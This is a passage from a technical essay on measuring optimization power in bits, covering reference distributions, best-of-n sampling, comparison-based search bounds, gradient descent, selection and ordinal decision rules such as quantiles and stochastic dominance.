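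The experiment helps, but a single pair of trials can't produce the figure of 11 bits. In a deterministic world, the same room without the robot always ends up the same way. If it ends up tidy, the robot scores 0, and otherwise it scores infinitely many bits. A score of 11 bits requires a range of slightly different rooms, of which 1 in 2,048 ends up tidy without the robot, and somebody has to choose that range. Baker is therefore right that the number isn't a property of the robot alone. But two people who agree on the range will get the same number, regardless of how much they know about robots.

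Another commenter disagreed with Baker and thought no measure of optimization could avoid choosing a reference distribution. Anyone who tried would end up with something equivalent to a particular one "while pretending it is 'objective'". The coin and bottle examples support this, since even plain counting assumes equal probabilities.

### Easy buttons and hard problems

The score depends on where a system ends up, not on how hard it was to get there. Somebody in the same discussion imagined two buttons that take the same effort to press. One brings about the best possible world by the presser's standards, and the other produces a taco. Pressing the first scores vastly more bits. A reader of Yudkowsky's post had made a similar complaint about a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now bring about outcomes that Einstein can't, but nobody would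 call him more intelligent than Einstein.

A large physical effect can also count as little optimization. An AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not land heads on its next toss can score only about 1 bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a gigantic structure around a star to power its checks that the coin is gone.

Yudkowsky's reply to a reader called Toby is the best answer to these cases. Toby compared two tasks that each require an output of ten million bits. In one, all the digits must be the same, so only two outputs succeed and success is worth 9,999,999 bits of optimization. In the other, the output must be an audio file of a pleasant song. Many more outputs succeed, so the task scores lower, yet it seems much harder. Yudkowsky pointed out that the first task looks easy only because people instantly see a short program that solves it. For someone who could only submit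 random outputs and learn whether they passed, the first task would be harder. He thought human ideas of how impressive a solution is should build on the simpler notion of optimization power, not replace it.

An observer can make the score reflect some of a task's difficulty by changing the reference distribution. If she compares the button presser with someone who stands in the same room and presses one of the two buttons at random, the best possible world has a probability of 1/2 and pressing its button earns 1 bit. The commenter who proposed the buttons anticipated this. A suitable distribution could reflect that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, but the commenter argued that finding the right distribution is then "the entire problem", because it already has to contain everything that makes one task harder than another.

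The formula computes a score from an ordering and a set of probabilities, and it can't correct probabilities that leave out the button.

### Removing the agent from the picture

Abram Demski raises a different problem in a passage from *Meaning & Agency*, which a commenter quotes under *Optimisation Measures*. His example comes from Yudkowsky. A friend drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict any single turn but is confident they will arrive. The visitor could measure the friend's optimization power by ranking outcomes according to how soon they arrive and comparing the result with a car that turns at random at every junction.

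Demski finds this baseline artificial. The visitor believes that the car will reach the airport whichever way it turns, because the driver is trying to get there. To construct a baseline in which the car turns at random and gets lost, the visitor has to forget that the driver has a goal while remembering everything else about cars and roads. That requires first separating the agent from its surroundings. Demski suspects that any general procedure for doing so would contain an "agency detector", so he regards the measure as a way to check an agent one has already found, not to find one.

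This is no obstacle on the tray, because the boundary between the machine and the coins is obvious, and Demski accepts that in many cases it is clear what to forget. Altair's choices for the crater and the rocket avoid the problem in another way. The observer spreads probability over everything consistent with a few facts, such as the planet's shape or the energy in the fuel, so she doesn't have to remove an agent from the world. However, the score then combines the effect of optimization with the effect of everything else she left out, and in the crater the whole score is due to the landscape.

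### Bits of optimization as evidence

Yudkowsky wrote that a highly optimized outcome is strong evidence for an optimization process, and that his measure "plugs directly into Bayesian updating". A commenter on his post compared this to a well-known fallacy about p-values, the probabilities scientists report for results at least as extreme as the ones they observed. Bayesian evidence depends on a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the actual result if there is an optimizer, divided by its probability if there isn't. P(s) covers a whole range of results, and it doesn't measure how probable the actual result is if an optimizer is present.

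An outcome that scores 10 bits can be evidence against an optimizer, even though the chance of doing at least that well without optimization is only 1 in 1,024. In the commenter's example, we know that any optimizer in this situation would reach at least 100 bits, so an optimizer would have done far better.

The same thing can happen on the tray. After three steps, the tray is certain to show three heads if T is working, while a fair tray without T has a 1/8 chance of showing them. Seeing three heads therefore favours the presence of T by 8 to 1, which agrees with the result's score of 3 bits. If the tray shows two heads, the score is 1 bit, but T can't be working, since it would have turned the last coin.

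The commenter thought the measure might work as evidence if an optimizer were equally likely to exert any number of bits. This is partly true. Suppose there are no ties and an optimizer is equally likely to reach any score from 0 to 100 bits. Each additional bit then doubles the likelihood ratio, but a score of 10 bits favours an optimizer by only about 15 to 1, not 1,024 to 1, because the optimizer's probability is spread over the whole range of scores.

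*What is optimization power, formally?* objects more broadly that Yudkowsky's account only describes Bayesian inference in general, applied to a vague "optimization process", and so can't help to identify the pace of AI development. Yudkowsky did allow for the missing half of the calculation. He wanted observers to estimate the optimizer's power as well, and with that estimate they can say how likely the actual result would be if the optimizer were present. Even without it, the bits limit how strongly the result can favour an optimizer. Learning only that a system did at least as well as s favours one by a factor of at most 2 to the power Ω(s), and reaches that factor only if the optimizer was certain to do at least that well.

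## Climbing an ordering by comparisons alone

A process can climb an ordering without the probability distribution needed to score the climb in bits. Some search procedures move up by learning only which of two states ranks higher, and never receive a number for any state. Machine T doesn't even need comparisons, because its rule already turns tails to heads. Comparisons matter when a searcher has to discover the ordering as it goes.

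### Keeping the best of several draws

The simplest procedure draws n states at random from the reference distribution and keeps the best. It compares each new draw with the best so far, so n draws take n − 1 comparisons. Engineers use this method, called best-of-n, with language models. The language model generates n answers to a prompt, a second model trained to predict people's preferences scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring answer.

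On a continuum without ties, we can calculate the average result exactly. Let U be the probability that a fresh draw would do at least as well as a given random draw. A tenth of all draws land in the top tenth of the distribution, and the same holds for every other fraction, so U is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The draw's score is −log₂ U bits, or −ln U nats, where one nat is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, bits.

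The chance that −ln U exceeds t is e⁻ᵗ. This is also the distribution of the time a radioactive atom takes to decay, if such atoms last one unit of time on average. The best of n draws has the highest of n such scores, so its average score equals the average time until the last of n atoms decays. While all n atoms remain, the next decay takes 1/n on average. The wait for the one after that averages 1/(n − 1), because atoms don't age, and the last atom takes an average of 1. Adding these up and converting to bits gives

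expected score = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / ln 2 bits.

One draw therefore averages 1.44 bits, and the best of eight averages 3.92. The medians are lower, at 1 bit and 3.59 bits, because a few draws score very high. Altair's *Draft* suggests one bit as the "default" amount of optimization, which is the median for a single draw but less than the average.

In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) uses the same reduction to decay times to find a different quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of best-of-n from the reference distribution. This divergence is the average, over the results of best-of-n, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each result is under best-of-n than under a single draw.

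Suppose a fraction u of the reference distribution is at least as good as the result. Any of the n draws could have produced it, and the other n − 1 must all be worse, so the ratio is n(1 − u)ⁿ⁻¹. For the best of n draws, 1 − u is below v with probability vⁿ, which makes the average of ln(1 − u) equal to −1/n. The divergence is therefore

ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n nats.

For n = 8 this is 1.20 nats, or 1.74 bits.

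| Draws | Comparisons | Average score in bits | Divergence in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1.44 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.16 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 7 | 3.92 | 1.74 |
| 64 | 63 | 6.84 | 4.58 |

The score measures how rare the chosen state is, and the divergence measures how much the choice has changed the distribution of results. An observer who sees one result may not know whether it is a single draw or the best of eight. If it is the best of eight, it gives her an average of 1.74 bits of evidence for that. A result at the top of the ordering favours best-of-eight by only 8 to 1, or 3 bits, however many bits it scores. A result at the median favours a single draw by 16 to 1.

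Both formulas hold for every ordering without ties. When ties are possible, the figures are lower. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the divergence formula, which many papers on language models had treated as exact, is only an upper bound when there are finitely many outcomes. With two equally likely outcomes, the true divergence never exceeds one bit, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. Someone who tosses the fair tray of three coins eight times and keeps the toss with the most heads averages 2.31 bits, with a divergence of 1.50 bits.

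*How to measure optimisation power* quotes a definition of a one-in-a-million solution, worth 19.9 bits, as one that would take a million random tries to equal or beat, and raises the question of what "a million random tries" means. Finding a solution at least that good takes a million tries on average, but a million tries find one only 63% of the time. By the formula for the score, the best of a million draws averages 20.8 bits, slightly more than 19.9 because some of the successes are much rarer than one in a million.

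### Hill climbers and evolution strategies

Best-of-n draws each state without using the earlier draws. A hill climber instead makes a small change to its current state and keeps the change only if the new state ranks higher, so it never moves down. On the tray, a climber that turns over a random coin, and turns it back unless the number of heads has gone up, reaches three heads from any start. From three tails it needs 5.5 tries on average, while T needs three steps. Only the comparisons direct the climber toward heads, so if someone reversed their results, it would climb to three tails instead.

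*The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016) describes a more elaborate example, CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which searches for low values of a function of several real numbers. In each round, CMA-ES draws points from a bell-shaped distribution and ranks them by the function's value. It then moves the centre of the distribution to a weighted average of the best points, with weights that depend only on rank, and adjusts the distribution's width and shape so that the shape comes to match the function's contour lines.

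Suppose one round produces the points −1, 0.5, 2 and 3, and the program averages the best two with equal weights. If it is minimizing x², the best two are 0.5 and −1, so the new centre is −0.25. If it is minimizing x⁶, the values are very different, but the ranking is the same, so the new centre is too.

In *Linear Convergence of Comparison-based Step-size Adaptive Randomized Search* (2013), Auger and Hansen call a method comparison-based if it uses a function's values only to compare points. Given the same random draws, such a method visits the same points throughout the search even if the values are transformed by any strictly increasing function. Measurement errors affect it only if they change the result of a comparison. It can even work without a function, if a person says which candidates she prefers.

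Besides an ordering of the states, both CMA-ES and the hill climber need a separate structure that relates the states to one another. CMA-ES averages points, which makes sense for lists of real numbers but not for arrangements of coins. The hill climber needs a definition of which changes count as small.

Some evolution strategies use more than order. *Convergence Analysis of the Hessian Estimation Evolution Strategy* (2020) examines one that estimates the function's second derivatives. Adding a constant to all the values or multiplying them by a positive number leaves its path unchanged, but other increasing relabellings can change it. The same two changes leave a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function equivalent, so this strategy uses cardinal information.

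### How fast comparisons can narrow a search

Using only comparisons limits how fast a search can go. The answer to "is this state better than that one?" is yes or no, so it carries at most one bit of information. After n comparisons there are at most 2ⁿ possible sequences of answers, so a searcher that makes no random choices can reach at most 2ⁿ different conclusions.

Teytaud and Gelly (2006), in *General lower bounds for evolutionary algorithms*, turn this into a bound that also covers searchers that choose at random. Suppose the best state could be anywhere in the space. To confine it to a fraction v of the space, and be right with probability at least 1 − δ, a searcher needs at least

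log₂(1/v) + log₂(1 − δ)

comparisons. Narrowing the search to a millionth of the space with certainty takes at least 20. Allowing a 10% chance of error saves less than a fifth of a comparison.

The minimum number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. Fixing one coordinate to within a thousandth of its range takes at least 10 comparisons, and fixing ten coordinates to the same precision takes at least 100. With ten coordinates, each comparison can reduce the remaining error by only about 7% on average. Teytaud and Gelly prove that no comparison-based method can avoid this slowdown, even on very simple functions.

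Some searches reach the bound exactly. Suppose someone ranks arrangements of a hundred coins by how many coins match a secret pattern. A searcher can turn over each coin once and keep the change if the new arrangement ranks higher. This finds the pattern in a hundred comparisons, the fewest that could distinguish 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, and scores 100 bits measured against fair coin tosses. Best-of-n with the same hundred comparisons would average at most 7.5 bits. The coin-by-coin search does better because each coin contributes to the ranking separately, and best-of-n can't use that.

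It also matters whether the searcher counts comparisons or states examined. Selecting the best four of eight candidates has 70 possible results, so it gives at most 6.1 bits of information. Ranking all eight has 40,320 possible results and gives up to 15.3 bits. The full ranking takes more comparisons but no more candidates, so it could help when candidates are hard to test but easy to compare. Teytaud and Gelly construct functions on which full ranking progresses faster per candidate than any method that only selects, though they describe their most extreme case as only of theoretical interest. Teytaud and Fournier, in *Lower bounds for evolution strategies using VC-dimension*, later tightened the bounds for continuous spaces and extended them to discrete ones.

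The bounds don't apply to gradient descent, which repeatedly moves a point downhill along a function's slope. A slope is a real number, so at unlimited precision it can carry any amount of information.

### Gradient descent

In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair used gradient descent as an example of optimization that doesn't require a measure of how much better one state is than another. Unlike an agent, he argued, gradient descent just uses the slope to move in the direction that makes the number smaller, though he wasn't totally confident that nobody could describe it as calculating an expected utility.

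His description is right about the direction of each move but leaves out its length. In standard gradient descent, the next point is x minus a fixed step size times the slope at x. The functions x² and x⁶ rank all points the same way, by distance from zero, but they can give steps of different lengths. With a step size of 0.1 and a starting point of x = 1, the slope of x² is 2, so the point moves to 0.8, while the slope of x⁶ is 6, so the point moves to 0.4.

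The labels can determine whether the point climbs. The function 10x² also ranks points by their distance from zero, but its slope at 1 is 20, so a step from 1 takes the point to −1. The next step takes it back to 1, and it alternates between these two tied points forever.

| Function to minimize | Slope at 1 | Next point, gradient descent | Next point, sign-based step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x² | 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
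| x⁶ | 6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 10x² | 20 | −1 | 0.9 |

*LM-CMA* (2015), which presents a version of CMA-ES for problems with many variables, notes that replacing a function f with f³ affects gradient-based methods but not comparison-based ones.

Gradient descent depends on the function's absolute scale, which even a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function doesn't have. Multiplying all utilities by ten doesn't change what they mean, but multiplying x² by ten stops the descent from working, just as a step size ten times as large would. So the numbers gradient descent uses aren't von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, although one participant in the discussion with Altair called it "a form of local utility minimization".

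A sign-based step uses only the ordering. It moves each coordinate up or down by a fixed amount, depending on the sign of the slope, and the sign shows only which direction leads to better states nearby. Fixed steps can overshoot. If the best state is zero, a point that starts at 0.95 and moves in steps of 0.1 eventually alternates between 0.05 and −0.05. A searcher could stop this by accepting only improvements, or get closer to zero by shortening the steps over time.

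Altair's claim also holds if the steps are extremely small. A smooth relabelling whose slope is always positive changes the length of the gradient but not its direction, so the point follows the same path at a different speed. An observer needs only the ordering to judge whether the point climbs. She can see that 1, 0.8 and 0.64 are successively closer to zero without knowing which function produced them. Gradient descent on x² is therefore optimization by the ordinal definition, even though the procedure uses magnitudes.

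### Natural selection

Altair made the same claim about natural selection, which he described as generating random mutations, "and then some of them die". But in standard models of evolution, each type's share of the next generation is its current share times its fitness (its average number of offspring), divided by the population's average fitness.

If three equally common types have fitnesses 1, 2 and 3, the average is 2, so the middle type keeps its share of one third. If the fittest type has fitness 10 instead, the order of the types stays the same, but the average rises to 4.33 and the middle type's share falls to 2/13, or about 15%.

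| Type of selection | Fitnesses | Lowest type | Middle type | Highest type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional to fitness | 1, 2, 3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Proportional to fitness | 1, 2, 10 | 1/13 | 2/13 | 10/13 |
| Best two thirds breed equally | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Best two thirds breed equally | 1, 2, 10 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The last two rows show truncation selection, in which a breeder ranks the population, lets a fixed fraction reproduce equally and discards the rest. This method uses only the ranking, although somebody has to choose the fraction. It is also closer to Altair's description, since it depends only on which individuals survive.

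CMA-ES, as Hansen describes it, uses truncation selection. *Theoretical foundation for CMA-ES from information geometric perspective* (2012) shows that an algorithm that weights points by their raw fitness values instead of their ranks follows the steepest increase in expected fitness. Unlike the rank-based version, this algorithm is affected by relabelling.

Some facts about proportional selection do depend only on the order of the fitnesses. The fittest type is always at least as fit as the average, so its share never falls. If fitnesses stay constant and no new types appear, it eventually takes over. So if we rank populations by the share of the fittest type, selection moves them up the ordering for any fitness values that keep the types in the same order. But we need the actual values to predict how fast the populations rise and what happens to the middle type along the way.

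### Effort and the shape of the landscape

Neither the ordering nor the number of bits measures how much searching a climb took. The coin-by-coin search scores 100 bits for finding the secret pattern on a tray of a hundred fair coins. A computer that tried every arrangement would get the same score, even though it could need up to 2¹⁰⁰ tries.

Hansen insists that any measure of a search method's performance must consider the number of times it evaluates the function as well as the value it reaches. One of Yudkowsky's readers similarly complained in 2008 that the measure proposed in *Measuring Optimization Power* didn't refer to the number of trials, or to how many of them had to happen one after another, and saw no reason to call it "power".

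The same complaint came up in the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power*, where a critic pointed out that exhaustive search would get the highest possible score. The reply was that the score belongs to a whole system, including its hardware and the time available, so an AI that would be smashed within a year would achieve nothing by exhaustive search. This is a fair answer for a system with a deadline, though "nothing" is too harsh if the system can use the best state it has found so far. After trying a million states in random order, it would do about as well as best-of-n with a million draws. On this account, the critic's main point still holds, because the same search gets a different score if it runs for ten years instead of ten minutes.

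Even with equal limits on time and hardware, the score doesn't measure ability. Another commenter in that discussion compared two problems. One is to find the number that gives a required total when added to a given number. The other is to find true-or-false values that make a complicated logical formula true, and nobody knows an efficient way to do this for every formula. If the problems are chosen so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, solving each earns the same number of bits. Yet a desk calculator can solve the first, while a program that could solve the second for any formula would be extraordinarily powerful.

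A reader called David, also commenting on *Measuring Optimization Power* in 2008, raised the issue of the landscape's shape. He imagined a three-dimensional terrain with higher points ranked higher. One optimizer climbs the only hill in its terrain, and another finds the highest peak in a terrain with many hills. Even if the terrains are the same size and both summits are equally likely to be reached by chance, the second optimizer seems more powerful, because a simple hill climber would probably get stuck on a lower peak.

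Yudkowsky replied that David was trying to measure effort, whereas Yudkowsky's own measure doesn't describe the space relative to a particular search method. He argued that a problem hard for one mind may be easy for another, and that the neighbouring solutions a human would consider differ from those natural selection can reach from a strand of DNA. He added, ironically, that since a program could now play provably correct checkers, playing checkers required no optimization power. When readers took this literally, he explained that he considered the program the most powerful possible optimizer for checkers from the standard opening, if not the most efficient.

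The tray example supports his point that hills depend on the searcher. Suppose the tray's owner ranks arrangements first by the number of matching neighbours and then by the number of heads, so that HHH ranks first and TTT second. A climber that turns one coin at a time gets stuck at TTT, because every arrangement within its reach ranks lower. A climber that can also turn all three coins at once goes straight from TTT to HHH. The ordering and the bits are the same for both climbers, but only the first has two hills.

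This doesn't answer David's objection, since one can still compare two searchers on the same terrain. David then suggested defining an optimizer's power relative to a class of terrains and averaging its results over them. For the tray, we could use the orderings by heads and by matching neighbours. A searcher that checks all eight arrangements scores 3 bits on both. The climber that turns one random coin at a time always scores 3 bits on the first. On the second, if it starts from a random arrangement, it ends at TTT a third of the time and averages 2.67 bits. Its overall average is therefore 2.83 bits, which reflects its weakness on terrain with more than one hill. The average depends on which orderings the observer includes and how much weight she gives each, and it still doesn't account for the work of checking every arrangement.

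## Comparing systems whose outcomes are uncertain

When chance affects where systems end up, comparing them requires ranking lotteries (probability distributions over states), but the observer's ordering ranks only the states themselves. Bagiński gives the example of two systems that act on the same environment, which has four possible states. A1 reaches the best state or the third best, each with probability 0.5. A2 reaches the second best with probability 0.99 and the worst with probability 0.01. He concludes that the observer can't compare their expected results from the ordering alone and needs a function that assigns a real number to each state.

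Altair had used a similar example to explain why agents need utility functions. An agent at the middle of five levels can choose between two lotteries. The first gives a 30% chance of level 2 and a 70% chance of level 4, and the second gives a 40% chance of level 1 and a 60% chance of level 5. He argued that to decide, the agent needs a numerical measure of how much better each level is than the one below it. Another participant replied that an agent can act without ranking the lotteries, for instance by picking one at random. That is true, but picking at random doesn't help an observer who wants to know which of two systems does better.

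### When all utility functions agree

Some lotteries can be ranked without assigning numbers to the states. One lottery first-order stochastically dominates another if, for every level of the ordering, it gives at least as high a chance of reaching that level or better, and for at least one level it gives a higher chance.

| Level | Chance that A1 does at least this well | Chance that A2 does at least this well |
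| --- | --- | --- |
| Best | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second best | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Third best | 1 | 0.99 |
| Worst | 1 | 1 |

A1 has the higher chance in the first and third rows and A2 in the second, so neither dominates.

Dominance is the same as agreement among all utility functions that fit the ordering. To see why, let the four states have utilities u₁ > u₂ > u₃ > u₄. A system's expected utility is u₄ plus each gap between neighbouring levels, multiplied by the chance that the system gets above that gap. Subtracting A2's expected utility from A1's gives

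0.5(u₁ − u₂) − 0.49(u₂ − u₃) + 0.01(u₃ − u₄).

These three coefficients have mixed signs, so neither system dominates the other. A large enough middle gap favours A2, and a small one favours A1. If one system dominated, all the nonzero coefficients would have the same sign, and the sizes of the gaps couldn't change the result.

| Utilities, best to worst | A1 | A2 | Higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
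| 1, 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.55 | 0.89 | A2 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 1.98 | A1 |

Both rows express the same ordering. Bagiński is therefore right that the ordering doesn't determine which system has the higher expected utility.

He would be wrong about some other pairs. A system that reaches the second best or third best state, each with probability 0.5, does worse than A1 by every utility function that fits the ordering. But such pairs become rare as the number of levels grows. Suppose we draw two lotteries over k levels at random, with all lotteries equally likely. Each lottery's chances of reaching each level or better then behave like k − 1 random points between 0 and 1, sorted by size. A standard counting argument shows that every point in the first set is higher than the matching point in the second with probability 1/k. Either lottery can be the better one, so dominance ranks 2/k of all pairs.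 That is half of them with four levels and about 2% with the 101 levels of a hundred-coin tray. Real systems aren't random lotteries, and a working machine often dominates a broken one. But the observer shouldn't count on dominance to rank two machines that both work fairly well.

### Judging a system by one quantile

The observer could rank every pair of systems by running each system many times, sorting its results from worst to best, and comparing the results at one fixed position. The τ-quantile of a lottery is the lowest level such that the chance of ending at or below it is at least τ. In *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Manski (1986) proposed that a rational agent might maximize such a quantile instead of expected utility. He proved that the agent's choices stay the same under every strictly increasing relabelling of the levels.

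| Position in the sorted results | A1 | A2 | Higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest 1% | Third best | Worst | A1 |
| From 1% to 50% | Third best | Second best | A2 |
| Above 50% | Best | Second best | A1 |

The rule ranks A1 and A2 without a utility function, but the observer has to choose τ, and either one can rank higher depending on that choice. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) explains that the chosen quantile expresses an attitude to risk, as the shape of the utility function does in expected utility theory. In *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, Rostek (2010) treats τ as a scale of tolerance for downside risk, from extreme aversion at 0 to extreme tolerance at 1. At 0 the agent compares the worst possible results, and at 1 the best possible ones.

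This interpretation works well for Altair's pair of lotteries. Agents who maximize a quantile up to 0.4 prefer the lottery over levels 2 and 4, and those who maximize a higher one prefer the lottery over levels 1 and 5, so bolder agents accept the wider spread. Manski defines relative riskiness only for pairs like this, where the two cumulative distributions cross once. The distributions of A1 and A2 cross twice, so the most cautious agents choose A1 to avoid the worst state, moderately cautious ones choose A2, and bold ones choose A1 again for a chance at the best state.

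On a continuous scale, an observer who wants a summary that depends only on the ordering has to choose a quantile. Chambers (2009), in *An axiomatization of quantiles on the domain of distribution functions*, characterized quantiles by three conditions: the summary is order-invariant, like the order statistics of a trajectory; a dominating lottery never gets a lower summary; and a technical form of continuity holds. Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022), in *One axiom to rule them all*, needed only a slightly stronger version of order-invariance, which also allows continuous relabellings that merge some levels. They showed that any rule that assigns a real number to each distribution on the real line and meets this condition is a quantile.

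The median is the natural candidate for an observer who wants to favour neither caution nor boldness. Fadina and colleagues prove that, for distributions without gaps, it is the only summary that also behaves correctly when a relabelling reverses the order. But A1 has a gap at its median. Half of its results are the third best state and half are the best, so every level from the third best to the best qualifies as a median, and A2's median lies in between. Manski's definition takes the lowest of these levels, which favours A2, while taking the highest would favour A1.

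These theorems don't cover a list of four states, where a rule can refer to particular levels. Manski's "utility mass" rule, which he traces to Harald Cramér in 1930, maximizes the chance of a result above a fixed critical level. A1 wins by 1 to 0.99 if the critical level is the worst state, A2 wins by 0.99 to 0.5 if it is the third best, and A1 wins by 0.5 to 0 if it is the second best. The rule is the same as maximizing expected utility when utility is 1 above the critical level and 0 elsewhere.

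A quantile rule ignores most of the lottery. In Rostek's account, the agent picks one typical result and needs to know only which others are better or worse. That suits categories such as school grades, where any numbers would be arbitrary, but Rostek warns against using the rule when the spread of outcomes matters. If an engineer repairs A2 so that the 1% of cases in which it fails end in the third best state instead of the worst, the repaired system dominates the old one, yet every quantile above 0.01 is unchanged. Manski regards such ties as a defect and suggests comparing further quantiles whenever the first one ties. With a suitable sequence of quantiles, the dominant system is always strictly preferred, but the observer has to choose the sequence.

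She also can't evaluate a process in stages. The average of the averages at each stage is the overall average, a property known as the law of iterated expectation, but *A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation* (2026) notes that quantiles lack it. Suppose a system enters one of three equally likely conditions. In two of them it succeeds with probability 0.6, and in the third it always fails. The median result is success in two of the three conditions, so the median of the medians is success. But the system succeeds only 40% of the time overall, so its overall median result is failure.

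Using several quantiles together doesn't remove the choice either. According to *Spectral Aggregation of Quantile Preferences* (2026), each quantile evaluates a distribution at only one point, so combining the quantile preferences of several people can make one of them a dictator. Averaging the utilities at all quantiles gives expected utility again, which requires the numerical utilities the observer was trying to avoid.

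### Which system is more likely to do better

The observer could also imagine running both systems and compare how likely each is to end up higher than the other. If the runs are independent, A1 ends up higher whenever it reaches the best state, and also when it reaches the third best while A2 reaches the worst. This has probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505, so A1 is very slightly more likely to end up higher.

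The lead depends on the runs being independent. If a common cause made A2 fail only when A1 reached its best state, each system would win exactly half the time. If A2 failed only when A1 reached the third best state, A1 would win with probability 0.51. The separate lotteries of A1 and A2 don't determine which case holds.

With three systems, pairwise comparison can have a worse problem, because the resulting ranking can be a cycle. Suppose a red die has faces 2, 4 and 9, a blue die has faces 1, 6 and 8, and a green die has faces 3, 5 and 7, where each face is equally likely and higher numbers are better. Red beats blue in five of the nine combinations, blue beats green in five, and green beats red in five, so no die is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a cyclic ranking of three options gives no guidance in choosing among them. None of these dice dominates another,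 and dominance can never produce such a cycle, because having a greater chance at every level is a transitive relation.

*Decision-Making under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty* (Dubois, Fargier and Prade, 2013) gives an example of a cycle with the same 5-to-4 odds among three actions whose results all depend on the same uncertain situation. The paper compares the cycle to the Condorcet paradox, in which majorities of voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Each possible situation corresponds to a voter, and likelier situations have more votes.

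### Decisions without numbers for value or likelihood

Dubois and colleagues studied how much a decision maker can do with only two rankings, one of outcomes by desirability and one of events by likelihood. They assume no common scale for likelihood and desirability. Their rule ranks action f above action g if the situations in which f does at least as well as g are together more likely than those in which g does at least as well as f.

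With ordinary probabilities this rule can cycle, as the dice do. The cycles disappear if an event is treated as exactly as plausible as the most plausible situation in it, however many others it contains. Strict preference is then transitive, although ties still aren't. But the decision maker in effect looks only at the most plausible situations in which the two actions differ. For independent runs of A1 and A2, these are "best against second best", where A1 wins, and "third best against second best", where A2 wins. Each has probability 0.495, so A1 and A2 tie. If A1's chance of the best state rose to 0.51, A1 would win, and if it fell to 0.49, A2 would.

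Dubois and colleagues use an example from the statistician Leonard Savage to show how badly this can turn out. A cook has made an omelette with five eggs and wonders whether to add a sixth, which may be rotten. The numbers rank the outcomes, with 6 the best.

| Action | If the egg is fresh | If the egg is rotten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Break it into the omelette | Six-egg omelette (6) | Nothing to eat (1) |
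| Break it into a cup first | Six-egg omelette and a cup to wash (5) | Five-egg omelette and a cup to wash (3) |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette and a wasted egg (2) | Five-egg omelette (4) |

Under the rule, the cook should break the egg straight into the omelette if she thinks it even slightly more likely to be fresh than rotten, and throw it away if she thinks it more likely to be rotten. The cup is never the uniquely preferred choice, because breaking the egg into the omelette is better if it is fresh and throwing it away is better if it is rotten. Most cooks in serious doubt would use the cup, and a cautious quantile rule also selects it. If the egg has a 51% chance of being fresh, the 0.25-quantile is outcome 1 for the omelette, 3 for the cup and 2 for throwing the egg away.

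The paper also works in the other direction, starting from conditions on preferences that resemble Savage's, including transitive strict preference and at least three outcomes of different rank. If the decision maker must also follow the rule above, no ordinary probability measure fits her judgements of likelihood, except in degenerate cases. Dubois and colleagues conclude that purely ordinal decisions of this kind are either very risky or hardly ever decisive.

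Fargier and Perny (2013), in *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption*, traced the trouble to the assumption that preference between two actions may depend only on which of them does better in each situation. Under that assumption, if the ranking of outcomes is complete and the same in every situation that matters, every rule has the form that Dubois and colleagues studied. If strict preference is also transitive and there are at least three ranks of outcome, one group of situations overrides all the others. An action that does better throughout that group is preferred, whatever happens elsewhere. If each action does better in some of the group's situations, neither is strictly preferred.

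If ties must also be transitive, only a strict hierarchy of situations remains, which ranks systems by their outcomes in the most plausible situation and uses the next one only to break ties. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 fit this pattern because each is greater than the sum of those after it. Three equally likely situations allow cycles because no one of them outweighs the other two.

This theorem does not apply to quantile rules or dominance, because both compare one action's outcome in one situation with another action's outcome in a different situation, as the cook does when she weighs outcome 3 against outcome 2. Fargier and Perny suggest a version of dominance that requires only a ranking of likelihoods and is transitive but incomplete. They also suggest comparing both actions with a fixed benchmark and preferring the one that the benchmark is less likely to match.

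Bagiński also proposes measuring systems against a reference agent, such as one that does nothing. To apply this to A1 and A2, suppose the reference agent leaves the environment in each of the four states with equal probability, independently of how the other systems perform. The reference agent then does at least as well as A1 with probability 0.5 and at least as well as A2 with probability 0.505, so A1 ranks slightly higher. This comparison is complete and never cycles, but it again depends on a reference distribution.

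### Ranking by expected bits

Bagiński considers using that distribution to score each state in bits of optimization and then ranking systems by their expected score. A state's score depends on how likely the reference agent is to do as well.

| Reference probabilities, best to worst | Bits, best to worst | A1's expected bits | A2's expected bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2, 1, 0.42, 0 | 1.21 | 0.99 |
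| 0.10, 0.01, 0.80, 0.09 | 3.32, 3.18, 0.14, 0 | 1.73 | 3.15 |

A1 scores higher with the first reference distribution and A2 with the second, although the ordering and the two systems are the same. In the second row, the reference agent usually ends in the third best state and hardly ever in the second best. Moving from the third best state to the second best therefore adds about 3 bits, while moving from the second best to the best adds only 0.14. A large middle gap favours A2, as it did with utilities.

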